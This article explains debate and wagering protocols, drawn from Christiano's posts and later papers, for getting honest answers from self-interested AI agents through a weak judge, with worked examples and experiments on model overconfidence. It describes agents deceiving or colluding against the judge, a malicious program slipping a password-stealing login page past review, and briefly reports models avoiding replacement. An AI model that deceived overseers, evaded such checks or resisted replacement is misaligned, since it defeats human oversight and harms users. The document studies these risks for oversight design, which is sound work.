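# Debate and wagering protocols for getting useful work from self-interested AI agents

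## The problem of paying for work one cannot check

Debate and wagering protocols are rules for getting reliable answers and useful work from AI agents that may care only about their own reward. The agents argue, challenge one another's claims and stake points on what a judge would conclude. The judge has little time and knows less than the agents do, so it settles only a small part of what they dispute. The rules succeed if agents get the most reward by being honest. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), sketched several such schemes in a series of blog posts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) later proposed debate between two agents as a way to train them, in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers have since tried to prove when such rules reward honesty, and to test whether they do.

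Christiano's Arbital post *Adversarial collaboration* begins with an employer whose staff are much smarter than he is. This causes him no trouble for some jobs, such as laying out the components on a chip, because he can ask for proposals, test each one and pay according to the results. The employees' motives hardly matter, since greedy and devoted employees both do best by submitting the best layout they can find.

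Then he asks them to design an AI system that is smarter than any of them and will act on its own. He can build what they propose and try it in a range of environments. But the staff could design a system that serves their ends instead of his, and it would behave well while he was watching because that is how its makers get paid. His tests would not distinguish this system from one that serves him. He could pay only for designs that he understands and that seem clearly good to him, but then the staff will use their ingenuity to convince him.

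Suppose the employer's inspection catches 99 of every 100 flawed designs. That would be acceptable if the staff submitted designs at random. But staff who can predict the inspection will always submit one that it misses, so his success rate on ordinary flaws is almost useless for predicting whether he will catch the flaws in their work. He could raise his standards until nothing bad gets through, but Christiano points out that this might take more effort than coming up with the idea himself. Christiano suggested paying a second team to argue against the first.

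AI agents now produce a lot of work that is hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematical problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. Experts later found a mistake in one attempt that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. On 6 October the company released 722 more manuscripts, and it withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which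 a computer can check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement in each of these proofs is the one that matters, and people have to check the remaining results themselves. Nothing suggests that the model meant to mislead anyone, but a referee with 700 papers to review could not easily tell if it had.

Software teams face a similar queue. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people cannot review code as fast as agents write it, and that under time pressure their review becomes a formality. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when it is unsure or the risk is high. Practice may well be heading this way, but this does not solve the employer's problem. The reviewing agent also needs a reason to report what it finds, and the employer is no better able to check a thousand reviews than a thousand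 programs.

### The setting

All the protocols involve a *judge* and two or more *agents*. The judge is a person or a weaker model whose time is scarce and whose considered verdict settles disputes. The agents are AI systems that propose, argue or bet, and the judge does not know their motives. The judge controls a reward, which might be money, points that buy computing time, or the score that a training algorithm optimizes.

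The judge also needs to be good at answering small questions, and the agents need to be able to find one another's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent writes a large change to a codebase and another reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer challenges one step, a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A judge who has read none of the code can look up the version number and say who is right.

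In this setting, an answer counts as correct if the judge would reach it after enough thought. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes this explicit by modelling human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the protocol can query but not inspect. A protocol can therefore save the judge's time, but it cannot correct an error that the judge would still make after long reflection.

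A *self-interested* agent does whatever raises its own reward and has no separate wish to be truthful. This differs from malice, since such an agent has no reason to lie unless lying raises its reward. The term implies nothing about feelings or inner life, but it does assume that the reward outweighs anything else the agent might gain. In Christiano's story, the critics might be too lenient with a plan they want the employer to adopt, so Arbital recommends stakes large enough that both teams care much more about winning than about which plan he accepts.

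Self-interested agents can also cooperate against the judge. Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, another of Christiano's posts, describes ten programs of roughly human ability, of which one or two probably want to help. In that case, the rules only have to let the helpful programs prevail. If every agent cares only about points, none of them wants to help the judge, and Christiano names collusion as a significant concern.

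How well the assumption fits real systems is debatable. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, think it suits language models better than it suits people, because developers train the models to optimise an objective. Yet they also rely on evidence that models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement. Such an agent may still optimise well, but the judge's points will influence it only to the extent that it wants points.

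### The terms, in one dispute

The remaining definitions use the code dispute as an example. Alice is the coder, Bob is the reviewer, and the code does fail, because production runs an older version of the library.

A *protocol* is the set of rules for who may speak or stake what, how the judge reaches a verdict and who gets paid. Here Alice first states whether the code works. If Bob agrees, neither gains or loses points. If he objects, they take turns narrowing the disagreement until the judge can settle it by checking one fact, and the loser gives the winner a point.

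The *honest strategy* is to answer, argue and bet according to one's beliefs, within those rules. If Alice knows about the library, she reports that the code fails. When Bob thinks a claim is false, he objects and names the fault he believes it has.

A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Alice loses every point Bob gains, so they cannot both profit within the game by fooling the judge.

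An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Suppose that Alice reports the failure and Bob agrees, and that each could expose a false claim by the other. If Alice alone switched to "it works", Bob would point to the library and she would lose a point. If Bob alone objected to her true report, she would show the judge the version number and he would lose a point. Honesty on both sides is therefore an equilibrium, but only because Bob can find the fault. If he could not, it would also be an equilibrium for Alice to say "it works" and Bob to agree with whatever she said, and the judge would ship broken code. Irving and colleagues therefore base their hopes for debate on a claim they regard as empirical, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

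A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other strategy, no matter what the other agents do, which is a much stronger property. Honesty is not dominant for Alice. She could falsely claim that the code works, and if Bob carelessly objected to the wrong line, she would win the argument about that line and collect a point, whereas an honest report would have earned her nothing.

A game in which one player commits first satisfies the *Stackelberg condition* if the second player has a winning reply to every strategy the first can commit to. For example, Alice might give Bob her whole plan for defending the broken code in advance. If she plans to rely on the documentation, Bob looks up the version. If she plans to rely on a test that passes, he looks for an input that the test leaves out. The condition requires a winning reply to each plan, which can differ from plan to plan (∀A ∃B),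 rather than a single reply that beats every plan (∃B ∀A). In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the first player chooses the best commitment available, knowing that the second will reply as well as possible.

*Completeness* means that an agent defending a correct answer can win against any opponent. If the code did work, Alice could get the judge to accept it whatever Bob said. *Soundness* means that an agent defending a wrong answer will lose to a suitable opponent. Since the code fails, Bob can beat Alice's defence of it. A protocol needs both properties, because a judge who rejected every program would never accept a bad one but would also get no work done.

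Human verdicts are noisy, so the formal versions use probabilities. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a protocol has completeness *c*, which is above one half, and soundness *s*, which is below it. Against any opponent, an honest agent arguing for yes gets the judge to accept with probability at least *c* when the answer is yes, and an honest agent arguing for no keeps that probability to at most *s* when the answer is no. Any fixed gap between the two is enough, because one can run the dispute several times and take the majority verdict. An honest agent that wins 70% of single disputes wins the majority of eleven independent ones about 92% of the time. Repetition helps only against noise, and doesn't correct a blind spot that the judge has in every run.

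"Soundness" means two different things in this literature. The 2023 definition requires one honest Bob, fixed in advance, to withstand every possible Alice. In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob may depend on the Alice he faces, as in the Stackelberg condition, and the theorem limits her average payoff over many questions rather than her chance of winning each one. The proof constructs Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, so Alice must be fixed first.

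### Answers now, or rewards for training

People have put forward these protocols for two purposes, and a result that serves one may be of little use for the other.

The first purpose is to get the right answer to a particular question from agents as they already are. Arbital treats the ten programs this way, and they can spend their points on extra computing resources. The agents must already value the points, and the judge must be available whenever a serious dispute comes up.

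The second purpose is to supply the reward signal that trains the agents. The verdict in each dispute becomes a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the agents so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Irving and colleagues intended their scheme for this purpose. Two agents debate during training, but afterwards an agent can state its answer without a debate. In the 2023 scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate continues after training without any human in it, and the user trusts the first agent's output unless the second points out a flaw.

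Training takes less of the judge's time. One verdict can shape many later answers, and Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people need to settle only a sample of the debates. Training also depends less on the agents' original motives, since the algorithm changes an agent's behaviour whether or not it initially wanted points. However, the learning process has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay there, which a proof about equilibria does not guarantee. The guarantees for training are also usually averages. The 2026 paper counts a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the first agent correctly answers almost all questions from a given distribution. That is a sensible standard for a training signal, but it gives less assurance to someone with a single important question, particularly if the question is unlike those in training.

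### What economists know about hidden effort

Economists have studied employers and untrustworthy employees for decades using *principal-agent theory*, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and has different goals. One problem is *adverse selection*, where the agent hides what kind of agent it is before the principal hires it, much as a seller hides a used car's defects. The theory distinguishes this from *moral hazard*, where the agent hides what it does after being hired, like a worker who slacks off when no one is looking.

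Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner instead pays a bonus only for large finds, hard work adds one third to the miner's chance of earning it, so he will work hard if a third of the bonus covers the cost of his effort. In their example a $100 bonus is enough, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 without any monitoring.

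The owner can do this because he sees the gold. Principal-agent models usually assume that the principal can observe some such outcome, perhaps with noise, and tie pay to it. They also tend to assume that the principal knows what actions the agent could take and reasons at least as well as the agent. The employer in Christiano's story has none of these advantages. He may not think of many of the things his staff could do, and the only outcome he can observe is the finished system's behavior, which the system can stage for him. When outcomes are poor guides, the usual remedy is closer monitoring, but Rauba and colleagues note that this stops being practical once watching the work takes longer than doing it.

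The theory is still useful because it treats dishonesty as a fault in the payment rules. It also includes mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for agents whose preferences the designer does not know. But the employer lacks something observable to base payment on. Wagering and debate protocols use the judge's own verdict, including the verdict the judge would reach if given enough time.

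## Betting on what the judge would conclude

A judge can save time by having the agents bet on the verdict before they argue. *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020), a republished post from 2014, explains how such bets could work. In its example, Alice and Bob disagree and both want to persuade Judy, the judge. They bet on what she would believe after hearing them out, and she hears them only if the bets pay for her time.

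In Christiano's example, two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree about the number of trees in North America. Judy, the judge, knows nothing about the subject. Suppose Alice puts the number above 500 billion and Bob puts it below (the tree counts here are made up). Judy could propose that the loser of the argument pay the winner $100. If Bob refuses, she can accept Alice's claim without listening to either of them. If both agree, she hears the arguments and decides. Judy's conclusion settles the bet, so it can pay out even though nobody will ever count the trees. But if Judy would still be wrong after a full hearing, an agent who knew the truth would do best to bet on her wrong answer.

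### When Judy should listen

When Bob refuses an even bet, Judy learns only that he rates his chances below one half. To learn more, she can ask what odds each side would accept. Each bet can be treated as a ticket that pays its holder *S* if Judy ends up agreeing with them and nothing otherwise. Alice will pay up to *aS* for her ticket and Bob up to *bS* for his. If Alice only wants to maximise her expected winnings, *a* is her estimate of the chance that Judy will side with her.

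Judy collects *aS* + *bS*, pays *S* to the winner and keeps

*S*(*a* + *b* − 1).

Judy keeps *S*(*a* + *b* − 1) whoever wins, so the money gives her no reason to favour either side. Bookmakers earn their margin the same way. If the bets are in minutes of her time and the hearing would take her *T* minutes, she should hear the case when this amount exceeds *T*.

If Alice offers 0.7 and Bob offers 0.3, they agree about the likely verdict. Judy keeps nothing, but she learns that she would have a 70% chance of siding with Alice, and she can use that figure without a hearing. If they offer 0.6 and 0.2, no bet takes place, and Judy learns only that the chance is between 60% and 80%. If their offers add up to more than 1, each side thinks the other is mistaken, and Judy can profit from the difference.

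Suppose a hearing takes 30 minutes. If both agents accept odds of 2:1, then *a* and *b* are both 2/3, so each agent stakes two thirds of the pot. Judy pays the winner the pot and keeps the rest of the stakes, which equals a third of the pot. A pot of 90 minutes just covers her time: each agent stakes 60, and she collects 120, pays the winner 90 and keeps 30. If both agents will stake only 0.6 of the pot, she keeps a fifth, so the pot has to be at least 150 and each agent has to stake at least 90. A mild disagreement therefore gets a hearing only if both agents stake a lot.

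Judy starts with small stakes and raises them, because small bets are misleading. Christiano points out that Alice might risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believed, if this helped her persuade Judy. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that she has a 60% chance of winning, but each would give up five minutes on average for a chance to influence Judy. With a pot of 100 minutes, Alice will stake 65 and Bob 45, so they appear to disagree and Judy keeps the extra ten minutes. With a pot of 1,000, they will stake 605 and 405, and she still keeps ten. If they really disagreed, the amount she keeps would grow with the pot.

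The rule does not reward agents for offering their true odds. An agent that pays exactly what it thinks its ticket is worth expects to gain nothing, because Judy keeps the whole difference. If Alice thinks her chance is 2/3, she would rather pay less, say 0.6, and if Bob does the same, Judy's share falls from a third of the pot to a fifth. An offer is better read as a lower limit on the agent's confidence, unless the agent raised it to influence Judy.

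### Betting on parts of the claim

If the agents disagree about the whole claim, Judy still has to follow the whole argument. Christiano therefore lets them bet on its parts as well. Anyone may make a claim at any time, such as a summary of a forest survey. If Bob thinks Alice's summary is misleading, he can offer his own, and they bet on which one Judy would prefer. If their odds roughly agree, Judy uses those odds when she judges the larger argument. If their odds are far enough apart, she hears the smaller dispute and collects the difference.

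Suppose both agents know the facts about the trees and Bob is lying. Alice splits the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob's total is too low, at least one of his three figures must be too low. Say it is the figure for the United States. Alice bets against it, and if Bob stands by it, she splits the country at the Mississippi. Again, at least one of his figures must be too low. They continue until they disagree about a single hill, where someone can count the trees. North America covers about 25 million square kilometres, and halving that area 32 times leaves little more than half a hectare, so Judy would need to check only one plot out of about four billion. Bob would probably give up much earlier, since he has no reason to stake much on a lie he expects Alice to expose.

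Counting trees is an easy case because the counts for each region add up to the total. Christiano concedes that real experts would probably combine several estimation methods, or estimate the number of each type of tree on each type of land, rather than divide the question by geography. Judy might then have to decide how much weight to give a satellite estimate against a ground survey, which she can't do by addition. Honest experts will also have different information, so even when Alice is right, she can expect only a high probability of winning, not a guarantee.

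For this reason Judy judges each claim *in context*, asking which version would be the more helpful summary within the larger argument. The versions may differ on a question of fact, on a judgement call, or only in how they word the same point. She can use everything she has learned during the argument, but she has to read the claim as she would have read it at the beginning. If Bob says that a region has few trees, he can't defend this by explaining that foresters count only trunks above a certain width, unless Judy would have understood "trees" that way from the start. Otherwise he could win with a claim that was technically true but false in the sense she relied on.

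### Attention points

Dollars are an awkward currency for this, since a rich agent could buy as many hearings as it liked. Christiano suggests replacing them with *attention points*, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. She hands out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole question, and an agent with no points left can make no more claims. For each hearing, the two agents together spend at least one point per minute of her time, so the hearings can't take longer in total than she planned if she estimates their length correctly. Christiano leaves open how she would estimate this. She could guess, or the agents could bet on how long she will need. The estimate should leave out the time for sub-arguments, because the agents spend points on those separately.

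The agents also need enough points that luck does not decide the argument. If they bet on *N* claims of similar importance, Christiano advises against staking more than about 1/√*N* of the pool on any one of them. This is because when an agent makes *N* independent even bets of *s* points each, wins and losses partly cancel, and its total typically varies by about *s*√*N*. With a stake of 1/√*N* of the pool, this variation is as large as the pool.

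If there are 100 claims and each agent starts with 1,000 points, Christiano's limit is 100 points per claim. An agent that makes 100 fair bets of this size has about a 32% chance of running out of points through bad luck alone. With stakes of 50 points, the chance falls to about 5%, so a careful judge would keep stakes well below the limit.

The savings can still be large. A hundred stakes of 100 points total 10,000 points, ten times the agent's pool. Christiano uses the total stake as a rough measure of the time Judy would need to evaluate every claim, and he expects the ratio of total stake to pool to grow exponentially if each claim rests on its own sub-arguments. But stakes cover less of her time when the agents nearly agree. If both offer 0.6 and stake 100 points, the pot is about 167 and Judy keeps only 33. If there are 100 claims like the one that needed a stake of 90 for a 30-minute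 hearing, each agent also needs a pool of at least 900 points.

Going to Judy is expensive, so the agents have a reason to settle first. Suppose again that each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a pot of 150. If they bet with each other directly at even odds, each would stake 75 and expect to gain 15. If they go through Judy, each stakes 90 and expects to gain nothing. They would do better to spend ten points on finding out who is right, whether by doing more research, consulting another expert or paying Judy to answer one question, such as whether a sapling counts as a tree. If this brings their odds together, Judy gets a better-informed estimate and they keep most of their points. They might also settle on a falsehood, if both would gain more from that than from the points.

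### Wealth, boldness and shared interests

In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it objected that the odds would depend on which agent was richer and therefore more willing to take risks. A calculation supports this. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of winning is 2/3, but would dislike losing half its points as much as it would like doubling them. It will stake up to 0.65 points for each point of a 150-point pot if it has 1,000 points, but only up to 0.53 if it has 150. Two agents with 1,000 points each would leave Judy about 45 minutes, enough for a 30-minute hearing. Two equally confident agents with 150 points each would leave her about ten minutes.

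Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the agents will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If all the agents who expect her to accept a claim would together risk less than that, the scheme fails unless she gives them points to bet with, which risks some of her own attention. Giving every agent the same generous allowance would remove most of the effect of wealth, but some agents would still be more cautious than others. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had language models bet play money on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the first round, Qwen 3 Max Thinking bet the minimum of one coin on every question in one run but doubled its money in another. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) avoids the problem of differing caution by assuming that every agent cares only about its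 expected winnings.

Another commenter, Sebastian Marshall, wrote that he would hesitate to bet at 80:1 even on something he was 99% sure of. At 99%, his expected gain is 19 cents for every dollar he might win. But if someone is willing to take the other side, he may have made a mistake. If he puts the chance that he is wrong at 1 in 50, he expects to lose 62 cents instead. The economists' no-trade theorem extends this reasoning to show that, under certain assumptions, rational agents will not bet against each other at all.

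This need not be bad for Judy. If Alice and Bob each become less confident on seeing that the other will bet, their odds converge, and Judy gets their combined judgement without a hearing. But Bob's boldness may move Alice further than his knowledge warrants. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect, models were more likely to change their answers when their opponents were more confident, though the confident arguments may also have been better.

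Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models advice that supposedly came from another model of known accuracy. The models gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. They were also stubborn in some conditions. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it could not. Because models overweight opposing advice, an agent might win concessions by exaggerating its odds, and it would lose points for bluffing only if its opponent took the bet.

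cousin_it also thought the scheme worked best for yes-or-no questions. If Judy wants a number, both agents can mislead her. Suppose the true figure is 600 billion trees, but Alice and Bob both want her to overestimate it. Alice says 900 billion and Bob says 1,200 billion, and the bets help Judy choose between two wrong answers. Christiano agreed that one expert has to argue for the truth. The same failure can happen with a yes-or-no question, if both agents want her to say yes. With more answers than experts, it becomes less likely that somebody happens to favour the right one. He said he was relying on there being some experts who would defend the truth for its own sake.

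Agents that want only points may be more useful to Judy here than agents with opinions to promote. If Bob doesn't care what she believes, he can switch to 600 billion, because he can defend that figure down to the last hill. A third agent could also back it and take points from both of them.

### When both sides expect to win

The rule also depends on the agents judging their own chances fairly well. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this with ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models held 60 debates on six policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. In each, two models wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, and then wrote rebuttals and closing speeches. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

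Only one side can win a debate, so well-calibrated bets should average 50. The opening bets averaged 72.9 and the closing bets 83.3. Both models ended above 50 in every debate, and above 75 in 61.7% of them. In a single debate, two debaters with different information can both have good reason to be confident, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling such confidence on both sides logically impossible. But the averages are certainly too high.

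The overconfidence persisted when the models knew they were debating copies of themselves, and their average confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0 and ended at 57.1. Prasad and Nguyen could not check which individual bets were justified, because their panel of six AI judges was unreliable. The judges were unanimous in only 38% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of the time.

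These bets were statements of confidence rather than real wagers. Nobody paid the models, and under the betting rules that Prasad and Nguyen describe, the winner keeps its own bet and takes its opponent's. A higher bet therefore increases what a debater can lose but not what it can win, so a debater maximizing only its tokens would have bet nothing. The bets do seem to have been sincere, since another model judged that 94% of them matched the debaters' private notes.

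If agents made offers at these levels under Christiano's rule, they could get a hearing for very little. The table shows what it would take to pay for 30 minutes of Judy's time.

| Chance of winning that each agent claims | Judy's share of the pot | Pot needed (minutes) | Stake from each agent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equally matched and well calibrated) | 0% | no pot is enough | – |
| 57.1% (closing bets of copies told that their chance was 50%) | 14% | 212 | 121 |
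| 60% | 20% | 150 | 90 |
| 66.7% | 33% | 90 | 60 |
| 72.9% (opening bets between different models) | 46% | 65 | 48 |
| 83.3% (closing bets between different models) | 67% | 45 | 38 |

Equally matched agents who knew that they were equally matched would never pay for a hearing. Judy would see from their odds that she could go either way, and she could decide for herself whether to investigate. The overconfident pair would buy a hearing every time. Judy loses nothing on each hearing, since she receives 30 points for 30 minutes, but each agent loses 15 points on average while expecting to break even. With 1,000 points apiece, they could afford at most 66 hearings, too few for 100 disputed claims. Judy also can't tell from their bets which claims are in serious doubt, so she might spend her time on whichever disputes came up first.

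The agents would also be unlikely to settle privately. Christiano expects them to talk until their odds match, but in these debates the gap between the two sides grew from 46 points to 67 as they argued. When Prasad and Nguyen prompted models debating copies of themselves to consider why their opponent might win, confidence rose by only 3 points instead of 11. It still began at 67%, so the prompt reduced the rise but did not remove the initial overconfidence.

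If only one side is overconfident, all the points for the hearing come from that side on average. Suppose the true chances are even, Alice offers 0.5 and Bob offers 0.73. Judy keeps 23% of the pot, so they need a pot of about 131 minutes. On average, Alice breaks even and Bob loses 30 points. Over many claims, Bob will run out of points first, which is a problem if he knows more about trees. Agents that learned from such losses would presumably lower their offers, but Prasad and Nguyen's models had no losses to learn from.

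Newer models also overestimate themselves on other tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents judge whether solutions written by the same model would pass the tests on 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%. Telling the agents to look for bugs before estimating reduced the overestimate by up to 15 percentage points. This is encouraging for a scheme that gives an opponent points for finding mistakes.

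Overconfident estimates can still contain useful information. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that were valid for the test, its estimated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Still, when a conjecture it resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The size of a bet was also informative in Todasco's experiment, where the models bet on other models' answers. The smallest bets were right 74% of the time, compared with 168 of the 170 largest.

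Judy could therefore correct the odds using a record of past bets and verdicts. If agents that claim an 83% chance win only half their cases, she can treat 83% as 50%. Christiano expected his scheme to work best when the same agents often argue about similar topics, which is also when such a record would be most reliable. But nobody has shown that debaters' bets on their own success rank their chances as well as the estimates in these other tasks do. Prasad and Nguyen could not test this because they lacked trustworthy verdicts, and Judy would have to hear many cases in full to collect enough verdicts of her own.

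## Points, proposals and challenges in a group of mixed motives

Bets on the judge's verdict settle one dispute at a time. Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* uses these bets in a scheme for getting continuous work from its ten programs without knowing which ones want to help. Christiano calls the proposal very rough.

### The rules

Each program starts with a budget of points and runs slowly in its own environment unless it spends points on more computing power. At any time it may propose an action and claim that the judge would approve of it. The action could be an instruction for a robot, a message to show the judge, or a change to the scheme itself. The program also estimates how much the judge would be willing to pay for the time it spent on the idea.

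Any other program can challenge the action or the price. The proposer and the challenger then argue, and the judge arbitrates. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer collects its payment. If a challenge succeeds, the action does not go ahead and the proposer must compensate the challenger. A similar argument can settle the amount of compensation. Both sides may also win or lose many points during the argument.

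The rules set no separate penalty for a failed challenge. A program that challenges everything loses only what it bets in the arguments, so the bets alone have to deter frivolous challenges.

### A round with numbers

Suppose each program starts with 1,000 points, Alice is helpful and Bob is malicious (all amounts are made up). Each proposal uses 10 points of computing power, and the judge would award 40 points for a good one. A 30-minute hearing works as it did for the tree experts at odds of 2:1, so each side stakes 60 points and the winner receives 90.

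Alice proposes a repair to a web server. Nobody objects, so the repair goes ahead and she gains 30 points after paying for computing power.

Bob then proposes a new login page that secretly sends him users' passwords. Alice challenges it. Bob thinks he can persuade the judge, so they both bet, but the judge sides with Alice. Bob loses his stake of 60, pays Alice 40 in compensation and has wasted 10 on computing power. If he had refused to bet, the judge would have accepted the challenge without a hearing and he would have lost only 50.

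Finally, Alice proposes a second repair, and Bob challenges it with an invented story about crashes. The judge sides with Alice again, so she collects her payment and wins the bet.

| Event | Alice | Bob | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proposal, no challenge | +30 | 0 | none |
| Harmful proposal, Alice challenges | +70 | −110 | 30 minutes |
| Honest proposal, Bob challenges frivolously | +60 | −60 | 30 minutes |
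| Whole round | +160 | −170 | 60 minutes |

After five rounds like this, Alice has 1,800 points and Bob has 150. He has enough points for one more harmful proposal, which would leave him with 40, too few to bet in another dispute.

Bob does better if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly sides with him in one hearing out of ten. Each time she does, he gains 60 points and gets the passwords, but on average he still loses 93 points per attempt. A program that wanted only points wouldn't try, because it would have to win about 65% of its hearings to break even. But Bob wants the passwords, and he has enough points for at least nine attempts. Nine attempts give him a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Eight programs like Bob would get about eight harmful actions through before they ran out of points.

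Bob can also earn points by doing honest work. At 30 points each, 31 honest proposals give him enough points to make ten harmful ones, and on average one of those ten gets through. Budgets therefore remove programs that do nothing useful, but a program that behaves well most of the time can keep attacking forever.

### What the scheme needs

The scheme treats silence as approval, so at least one program must be willing to object and have enough points to do so. Alice, for example, must stake 60 points before she can win anything. If every program wants only points, the 70 points Alice gained for exposing Bob would tempt any of the others, unless they have agreed to keep quiet.

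The judge must also be able to decide the challenges. Christiano guesses that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments worked. This is a lot to ask, because the arguments might be extremely frequent and complicated, the arguers might be extremely smart, and he wants to spend almost no time on them. The initial budgets don't cap the judge's time. Ten budgets of 1,000 points would cover at most 333 hearings, or about 167 hours, but each good proposal earns another 40 points, which the programs can spend on more hearings.

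Finally, no single accepted action can be allowed to do irreparable harm, because a budget limits how many times Bob can try but not the damage from one success. Changes to the rules are particularly risky. Christiano lets programs propose them so that an honest program with enough points to convince the judge can close a loophole it finds. However, a malicious program could propose abolishing challenges, and if the judge agreed, nobody could challenge anything afterwards.

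The judge could instead use the arguments to identify the helpful programs and discard the others. Christiano suspects that identifying them may be especially hard, and that perhaps none of the programs is reliably helpful in every context. He wants to get useful work in the meantime, and he hopes that repeating the scheme could turn slightly helpful programs into very helpful ones.

### Paying someone to object

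In Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, the employer pays team B to argue against team A's plan instead of waiting for a volunteer to object. Team B doesn't need to want to help, and it has no budget that could run out. But the employer has to listen to criticism of every plan, whereas in the mixed group he hears only the proposals that someone challenges, so the two-team scheme suits a few important plans better than a constant stream of small actions.

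Christiano would like team B to be smarter than team A, to know more, and to have longer to think. Ideally, B would also see as much of A's reasoning as possible, which would make it very hard for A to mislead anyone deliberately. But a critic this strong can find something wrong with any plan, so team A gets several rounds to answer criticisms or fix the plan, and B has to find a significant flaw rather than a possible improvement.

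Team B might also make threats and emotional appeals, or claim that the problem is serious but too subtle to explain. The employer can then declare a tie, meaning he doesn't use the plan and doesn't pay B. This takes away B's reward for scaring him, though a team that wanted to block a good plan would be happy with a tie. If he wants another proposal after rejecting a plan, he hires a new team so the old one can't profit from its own failure.

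The employer can pay team A for plans that sound good to him, or only for plans that survive team B's criticism. Suppose he pays for plans that sound good, half of them have a serious flaw, and B exposes nine out of ten of these flaws. He will reject 45% of the plans, and one in eleven of those he accepts will be flawed. If he pays only for plans that survive, A has a reason to fix its mistakes, but also to learn which flaws B can't explain to him. Christiano prefers to pay for plans that sound good, if this works. He also considers adding a stronger team C, which could look for flaws that B missed, or coach the employer beforehand and pay a penalty whenever the employer accepts a plan that B later overturns.

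### What the theory of reputation proves

In a group of mixed motives, points act as a reputation because programs earn them with good proposals and lose them with bad ones. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) proved how well honest users can do in a community where others try to exploit them. In his main example, users can do each other favours. The giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains slightly more than 1 on average, but a particular favour may turn out to be worthless. If Bob says he got nothing from Alice, a single exchange can't show whether he was unlucky, she only pretended to help, or he is lying.

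Christiano's algorithm keeps a probability, for each pair of users, that they should deal with each other. All of these start at 1. After each exchange the users report what they gained or lost, and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities. He compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have received by dealing only with one another from the start. After *T* opportunities to interact among *N* users, the expected shortfall is at most of order

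*ρ*(*NT*²)^(1/3),

where *ρ* is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one exchange. This holds for every group of users who follow the protocol, whatever the others do. The conference version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), emphasises that it holds even if most users are malicious.

The theorem also covers a user who decides which resources to trust, so it can apply to one judge and ten programs, with *N* = 11. If *ρ* is 1 and we ignore the constant factor, the shortfall is about 0.22 per proposal after 1,000 proposals and 0.022 after a million. Each tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many proposals. For the favour example, Christiano estimates that a useful guarantee would take tens of thousands of interactions per user, and hopes better bounds could reduce this to hundreds.

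The shortfall is proportional to *ρ*, so if one action can do a thousand times more harm, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker. The judge must also be able to tell afterwards, at least on average, whether an accepted action was good for her, or she has nothing to report. The theorem assumes that honest users report truthfully, although they have no incentive to. A selfish user could gain by slightly understating what she received.

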